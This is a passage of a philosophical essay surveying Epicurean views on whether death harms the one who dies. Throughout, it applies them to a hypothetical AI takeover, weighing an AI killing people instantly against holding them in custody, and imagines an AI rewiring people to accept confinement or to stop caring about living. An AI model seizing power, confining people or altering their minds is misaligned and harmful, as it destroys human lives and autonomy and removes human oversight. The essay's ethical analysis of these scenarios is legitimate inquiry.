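An Epicurean could reply that planning requires only conditional judgements. The woman can think that *if* she is alive in ten years, she will be better off as a doctor than in a job that bores her. Such judgements are enough for many choices, but she can't use them to decide whether to take a drug that would keep her alive.

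### When death would be bad for the person

Another Epicurean argument is that anything bad for a person must be bad for them at some time, and there is no such time for death. Death has not happened while they are alive, and afterwards they no longer exist. Different philosophers have answered that death is bad for a person before it happens, at the moment it happens, afterwards, at all times, at some combination of times, or at no time in particular.

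On the first answer, death is bad for someone while they are still alive because it frustrates desires they have then. Ben Bramble (2014), in *Whole-Life Welfarism*, gives the example of Eric, who wants to write a great novel and would have written it if he had lived. Bramble doubts that Eric's later death makes his life worse while he is still alive. Fulfilling one's hopes in middle age may compensate for an unhappy youth, but it does not make that youth any happier. The answer also leaves out much of what death takes away. Bramble's Luna would have discovered poetry a few years later and loved it, but she had no desire for it when she died. A newborn has hardly any desires about the future, so this answer would make the newborn's loss in a takeover even smaller than the 3.0 weighted years given by the time-relative interest account.

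McClure's version, in *Death and Prudential Deprivation*, doesn't depend on desires. On this view, a future is bad for someone at a given moment if a better one is still open to them, so death is bad in the instant just before it, when the person could still have lived on. The loss therefore has a specific time, even for Luna. The view also implies that a wonderful future is bad for someone if a slightly better one was possible. McClure accepts this and adds that such a future is only very slightly bad.

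Ben Bradley, who also defends the life-comparative account, holds that death is bad for a person at every later time when they would have been living well. The 30-year-old would be worse off throughout the fifty years they should have had. Bradley gives the dead a well-being level of zero, which is lower than they would have had if alive. Bramble replies that the dead have no level at all, just as a radio turned all the way down makes no sound, rather than a sound with zero volume. He supports this with the example of Rip, who is very well off as a child and as an adult but unconscious for a long period in between. If Rip had 60 good years and 300 unconscious ones, counting the unconscious years as zero would make his average well-being only about a sixth of its level in the good years, which seems far too low for such a good life.

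Bradley could answer that the low average does not matter, because Rip's total is the same on either view. This is relevant to the takeover because the comparison between killing and custody uses totals. It adds up the years a person lives and does not require a score for the years after death.

Bramble thinks death can be bad for a person without being bad at any particular time, because it makes their life as a whole worse than it would have been. Bradley objects that this makes death bad for a different kind of reason from injuries, which make people worse off at particular times. It might then be impossible to say whether a given injury is worse than a given death. The same difficulty would affect a comparison between being killed and spending years in custody.

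Bramble solves this by judging injuries by their effect on the whole life as well. A broken leg hurts at the time, but on this view it is bad only if, and only because, it makes the person's life worse overall. Killing and custody are then bad in the same way, so we can compare them.

This solution changes how small harms count. Bramble argues that one more short, mild headache makes no difference to how good a life is, and so is not bad at all. If we simply add up quality-adjusted years, about 4.4 million people who each spend an hour at quality 0.9 instead of 1 together lose as much as the 30-year-old does by dying. Bramble would deny that headaches could ever add up to a death. By the same reasoning, some minor irritations of custody might not count as losses, though its larger restrictions still would. Someone who finds Bramble's claim about headaches hard to accept can still adopt his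 answer to the timing question.

### The time before birth

Lucretius, a Roman poet who followed Epicurus, asks his readers to look back at the endless time before they were born, which nobody finds frightening. He calls it a mirror in which nature shows us the time after our death. In *Prenatal and Posthumous Nonexistence*, Cyr sets out the argument in two premises: not existing before birth is not bad for a person, and not existing after death is not relevantly different. The conclusion is that death is not bad for the person either.

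Nagel thought that a woman who dies at thirty could have lived longer but could not have been born much earlier, because anyone born then would have been someone else. Rosenbaum replies that if the time of birth is essential to who someone is, the time of death should be too. His reply is not convincing, since it is easy to imagine the same woman surviving the accident that killed her. Cyr takes a better objection to Nagel from the philosopher John Martin Fischer. If a clinic freezes an embryo for years before thawing it, the person who develops from it could have been born earlier if the clinic had thawed it sooner.

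Frederik Kaufman tries to defend Nagel's idea by distinguishing the bare person from their memories, values and character. The woman might have been born a century earlier, but she would then have been so different that the good things in that life would not have benefited her as she is now. Cyr doubts that people care only about themselves as they are now, since many wish they had been born to richer parents, even though this would have changed them greatly.

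Anthony Brueckner and Fischer try to explain the difference between death and late birth by our attitudes to past and future pleasure. They describe a hospital patient who is testing a drug that causes an hour of intense pleasure and then erases the memory of it. The patient wakes up and learns from a nurse that they either took the drug yesterday or will take it tomorrow. Most people would hope that the pleasure was still to come. Brueckner and Fischer conclude that death takes away something we care about, while a late birth takes away past pleasures we are indifferent to.

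Fischer and Brueckner's original explanation implied that death is bad only when it takes away something the victim cares about. On that view, an AI could make its killings harmless by first making people indifferent to their future. Jens Johansson pointed out that not being tortured is good for someone even if they don't care about being in pain. Fischer and Brueckner now say that death is bad because it takes away pleasures that it is *rational* for the person to care about, whether or not they do.

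Duncan Purves thinks that Cyr's defence of this amended view makes it incoherent. As Purves reads it, if it is ever rational for someone to care about an event, it is rational for them to care about it at all times. It would then be rational to care about pleasures we missed before birth. In *Death's Badness and Time-Relativity*, Cyr answers with the example of a man who dislikes hoppy beer but comes to enjoy it over several years. It isn't rational for him to care about having one while he dislikes it, but it is rational once he enjoys it. So what it is rational to care about can depend on the time, and pleasures still to come can matter in a way that past ones don't.

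None of this proves that preferring future pleasures is rational, and Lucretius could say that the hospital patient is biased. But the comparison between killing and custody doesn't depend on whether the preference is rational. The philosopher Fred Feldman accepts that Lucretius has found a real symmetry and concludes that being born late is also bad for us. If Feldman is right, the 30-year-old has already lost something by not being born sooner. That loss is the same whether the AI kills them or keeps them in custody, so it doesn't affect the comparison, and neither do the years they have already lived. Lucretius's argument threatens the comparison only if we are more certain that late birth is harmless than that early death is bad.

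### Bad for a life but not for the person

Some modern defenders of Epicurus concede that a longer life can be better but deny that the person who dies young is worse off. In *Death as a fact of life* (2020), Matej Sušnik builds on Shelly Kagan's suggestion that people and their lives are different things and should be assessed differently. On this view, a person consists of a body and a mind, so a change must affect one of them to be good or bad for that person. A life is more like a collection of facts, including how long it lasted and what the person achieved.

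Sušnik illustrates this with Sisyphus, whom the gods condemn to roll a stone uphill forever. If the gods also gave him a strong desire to roll stones, he would be doing well, although his life would still be empty. Dying young can likewise make someone's life less worth choosing, because the life contains fewer good things. But being dead doesn't make the person's body or mind worse, since the person no longer exists. Frugé mentions a related proposal by James Stacey Taylor (2012), that death can be a harm *for* a person without being a harm *to* them.

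Sušnik also imagines a woman who enjoys the greatest possible pleasure throughout her life and dies painlessly in her sleep at thirty. A longer life would have contained more pleasure, but she could not have been better off at any time while she was alive. Sušnik takes this to show that a longer life would have been better without being better for her. But the example shows only that her level of well-being could not have been higher. The two sides still disagree about whether more time at that level would have been good for her.

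On this view, killing the 30-year-old in a takeover makes their life much worse but leaves the person no worse off. Confining them harms both the person and their life if it damages their health or makes them miserable. Survivors whom an AI had rewired to love their confinement would, like the contented Sisyphus, be doing well while leading poor lives.

It is unclear why we should care more about the person than about the life. Sušnik thinks people sometimes care more about their lives. He compares two architects. One is famous until a week after death, when a bridge collapses and destroys the architect's reputation. The other becomes famous only after dying. He expects most people to choose the second life, even though neither architect will be alive to experience the change. Someone choosing between death and custody could likewise ask which life is more worth choosing. A short life without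 custody and the same life with fifty more tolerable years in custody would then rank much as they do on the deprivation account.

Rubio (2021), in *Death's Shadow Lightened*, raises a different objection to the deprivation account. Almost everything we do means missing something good, as when going to a free exhibition means missing a concert. Rubio argues that something so ordinary can't explain why people treat death as one of the worst things that can happen to anyone. He compares an epidemic that kills everyone in a remote village, where nobody outside will mourn them, with cases in which people survive but miss good things. In one, hackers shut down a dating website for a day, and many people never find the partners they would have met. Even if the total loss is the same in both cases, preventing the epidemic seems much more important.

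On the takeover figures, too, killing two 30-year-olds takes away 100 quality-adjusted years, the same as keeping five 30-year-olds in custody for fifty years at quality 0.6. If saving the two lives seems much more urgent than preventing the custody, something other than the total loss must explain why.

Rubio argues that other accounts of death's harm fail too, and concludes that death can't be a serious harm to the person who dies. But his cases could support the opposite conclusion, that dying involves a harm beyond the lost years. The philosopher David Benatar, who thinks death is bad partly because it destroys the person, would say so. McClure objects that if someone died for only an instant and then went on living as well as before, being destroyed wouldn't seem to have harmed them. Our reactions to Rubio's cases can also be explained without any extra harm. We may think it worse for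 a few people to lose everything than for many to lose a little, or we may be reacting to how wrong it is to kill.

### Good to live, though not bad to die

Epicureans can make a larger concession by accepting that living on is good for a person while still denying that death is bad for them. McMahan rejects Epicurus's argument, so he does not think this position is necessary. He develops it for people who find the argument convincing but still want to say that killing is wrong and that choosing death can be irrational.

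He begins with people who do not yet exist. It would be wrong to create someone whose life would be utterly miserable, and the best explanation is that existing would be bad for them. If so, coming into existence with a life worth living can be good for someone. Continuing to exist can be good in the same way, and it is easy to say who benefits, because that person still exists.

A principle that McMahan calls the Comparative View challenges this position. It holds that if an event is good for someone, the alternative must be worse for them, unless the alternative would be at least as good. Living on could then be good for the 30-year-old only if dying would be worse for them. Epicurus denies that dying would be worse, so it seems he must also deny that living on is good.

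McMahan answers by rejecting the Comparative View in cases like this. The view is plainly true when the person exists in both outcomes. If freedom is better for a prisoner than prison, for example, then prison is worse for the prisoner than freedom. But he sees no reason to extend the view to choices where the person exists in only one outcome. So he says that living on is good for a person but not *better* for them than dying. Death is bad only in what he calls a quasi-impersonal way, because it prevents something that would have been good for someone.

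The position is less strange than it sounds, because McMahan lets us say that dying would not be as good for a person as living on, which is enough to rank the two. The position's main weakness is that it makes a death bad in the same way as the failure to create a happy person. Most people see a great difference between killing a woman of thirty and deciding not to have a child. McMahan agrees, since death happens to actual people and never existing does not. This is one of his reasons for preferring to reject Epicurus's argument outright.

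Others have defended similar positions. Aaron Smuts's paper *Less Good but Not Bad* states one in its title, and Philosophical Disquisitions' *Is Death Bad or Just Less Good?* (2012) introduces the paper as a defence of Epicurus. Frugé attributes to David Hershenov (2007) the idea that more life can be good even though death can't be bad. *Good to die* goes further, arguing within an Epicurean framework that death is almost always good for the person who dies, but often less good than not dying. Even if that were true of people an AI killed, it would give them no reason to prefer being killed to comfortable custody.

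### What the different versions imply for a takeover

The strictest Epicurean view is that being dead is neither better nor worse for a person than being alive. People killed instantly and painlessly would then lose nothing, however many good years they had ahead. But the view also implies that being killed is no better for them than living in custody. As Frugé notes, an Epicurean of this kind should neither regret a death that ends a happy life nor welcome one that prevents suffering. If an AI planned to torture someone for ten years, being killed first would not be better for that person. This is at least as hard to believe as the claim that people lose nothing by being killed.

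A strict Epicurean might instead judge the two fates only by what is bad in them. Being dead contains nothing bad, while custody probably contains some pain. The pleasures of custody would not count in its favour, since the dead are no worse off for missing them. One toothache in fifty happy years would then make custody the worse fate. But ordinary lives contain toothaches too, so the same reasoning would favour a painless death over almost any life, even without a takeover. Epicurus did not reason this way, since he wrote that a wise person gladly accepts another pleasant day.

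If living on can be good even though death is not bad, the result is close to that of the deprivation account. Custody with any positive quality of life gives the 30-year-old in the standard example something good, which being killed does not. The table applies these views to that example, with every year counted equally and losses measured against an ordinary life.

| View | Cost of instant, painless killing | Cost of fifty years in custody at quality 0.6 | Better fate |
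|---|---|---|---|
| Deprivation account | 50 | 20 | Custody |
| Being dead is neither better nor worse than living | None | 20 | Neither |
| The same, but choosing by what is bad alone | None | Any suffering it contains | Being killed, if custody contains any suffering |
| Living on can be good, though death is not bad | None, though it prevents a good worth 30 | 20 | Custody |

On most of these views, the 30-year-old loses 20 in custody. Even an Epicurean can compare custody with the ordinary life, because the person exists in both. Custody can still be better than being killed, even where the loss from killing is listed as "none". In the last row, for example, custody is worse than the ordinary life and killing is not bad at all, but custody is still the better fate because only custody gives the person anything good.

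On both the deprivation account and the view in the last row, severe enough suffering could still make custody worse than being killed. The dispute is therefore about tolerable or pleasant custody. Only the strict views deny that such custody is better than being killed, and they have consequences for ordinary life that few people would accept.

### Lives that are already complete

Voorhoeve accepts the deprivation account and still reaches Epicurus's conclusion, but only for some people. On his reading, a good life requires tranquillity, or freedom from pain and anxiety. People reach it by shedding false beliefs and keeping only desires that are unlikely to be frustrated. In the ancient world, a 20-year-old had about an 8% chance of dying within five years, so anyone who badly wanted a long life had good reason to be anxious.

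Someone who has become tranquil in this way wants any time they have to be pleasant, but doesn't want to stay alive to have more of it. Voorhoeve argues that something can be bad for a thoughtful, well-informed adult only if it thwarts one of their desires. Death thwarts none of this person's desires, so their life is already complete, and fifty more tranquil years would not make it better than five would.

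Unlike the "full cup" view, this view makes a complete life depend on tranquillity rather than on reaching seventy, so a person could have one at thirty or still lack one at eighty. Someone still on the way to tranquillity can lose a great deal by dying, and the ancient Epicurean Philodemus thought some young people died miserably for this reason. Voorhoeve also restricts his claim to adults, so death can be bad for young children, who have not yet formed desires about the future.

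If Voorhoeve is right, how the two fates compare depends on the person and the conditions of custody. A woman with young children and a half-finished book would lose by being killed and gain from tolerable custody. For a tranquil person, death would be no loss and even the most pleasant custody no gain. Painful custody would be worse for them than death, since Epicureans thought it reasonable to prefer dying to severe, prolonged pain.

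Custody might also destroy tranquillity or keep people from reaching it. A tranquil person must have good reason to think serious harm is unlikely. Epicurus believed this was possible only in a fairly stable society with laws and basic rights. People in custody could not enforce any rights against the AI. Unless they had good evidence that it would keep treating them well, their peace of mind would depend on a belief they could not justify.

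An AI could try to create complete lives artificially, by altering people until they no longer cared whether they went on living. On Voorhoeve's view, this would not make killing them harmless. He allows that death can be bad for an adult who has lost the relevant desires through mental illness but would regain them if cured, and people altered in this way would be in much the same position. He also thinks tranquillity is worth more when people reach it through their own understanding, so someone who feels safe only because they trust a magic amulet has a pleasant life but not the best one.

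The weakest part of the argument is the claim that death is bad for someone only if it thwarts a desire. In Bramble's example, Luna would have loved poetry if she had lived, and she seems to have lost this even though she had never wanted it. A tranquil person could lose undiscovered pleasures in the same way. Voorhoeve also admits that becoming tranquil requires serious sacrifices, including giving up projects that might fail and having no loved ones whose happiness depends heavily on one's survival. Even if his argument is right, few people alive at the time of a takeover would have complete lives.

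### What an Epicurean can still count against killing

In 2025, Émile Torres considered a superintelligence that kills everyone instantly, without suffering or warning. Torres broadly agrees with the philosophers who think only the process of going extinct is bad, but points out that their verdict on this scenario may depend on whether they accept Epicurus's view that death is not bad for the person who dies. Those who accept it have very little reason to object to instant extinction, while those who think an early death is bad for the person who dies would consider it a disaster for more than eight billion people.

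People killed in a real takeover would probably suffer first, and an Epicurean can count their pain and fear as bad for them. Rosenbaum agrees that dreading death is bad for people, though he thinks this suffering is pointless. Someone who dreads the dentist suffers from the dread and then from the drill, but someone who dreads being dead suffers only from the dread.

Knowing that everyone is about to die might be worse than facing only one's own death. Torres notes that people comfort each other in hard times by saying it is not the end of the world, which would no longer be true. People facing extinction could not hope that their children would live on or that anyone would continue their work. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that many people who knew extinction was near would lose interest in much of what had made their lives worthwhile. Epicurus's advice not to fear being dead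 would give little comfort to parents who were afraid for their children.

Even terrible fear would be only a small part of the loss on the deprivation account. Suppose people had a month's warning and spent it at quality −0.5 instead of 1. The 30-year-old would lose 0.125 of a quality-adjusted year to fear, or none if the AI gave no warning, compared with about 50 to death.

An Epicurean who counted only what people feel would also have to accept the strange conclusion that an AI painlessly killing everyone in their sleep would be less bad for the people alive at the time than it killing half of them the same way. If it killed half, the survivors would grieve and worry that they were next, but if it killed everyone, nobody would be left to grieve or worry.

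An Epicurean can avoid that conclusion by counting wrongs as well as harms. McMahan thinks that killing someone with only a day to live is seriously wrong because it fails to respect them. If he is right, killing can also be wrong when the victim loses nothing. An AI that killed eight billion people without their consent would then wrong each of them, even if it left none of them worse off. But an AI that kept people in custody against their will would wrong them too, so the Epicurean would still have to show that killing was the greater wrong.
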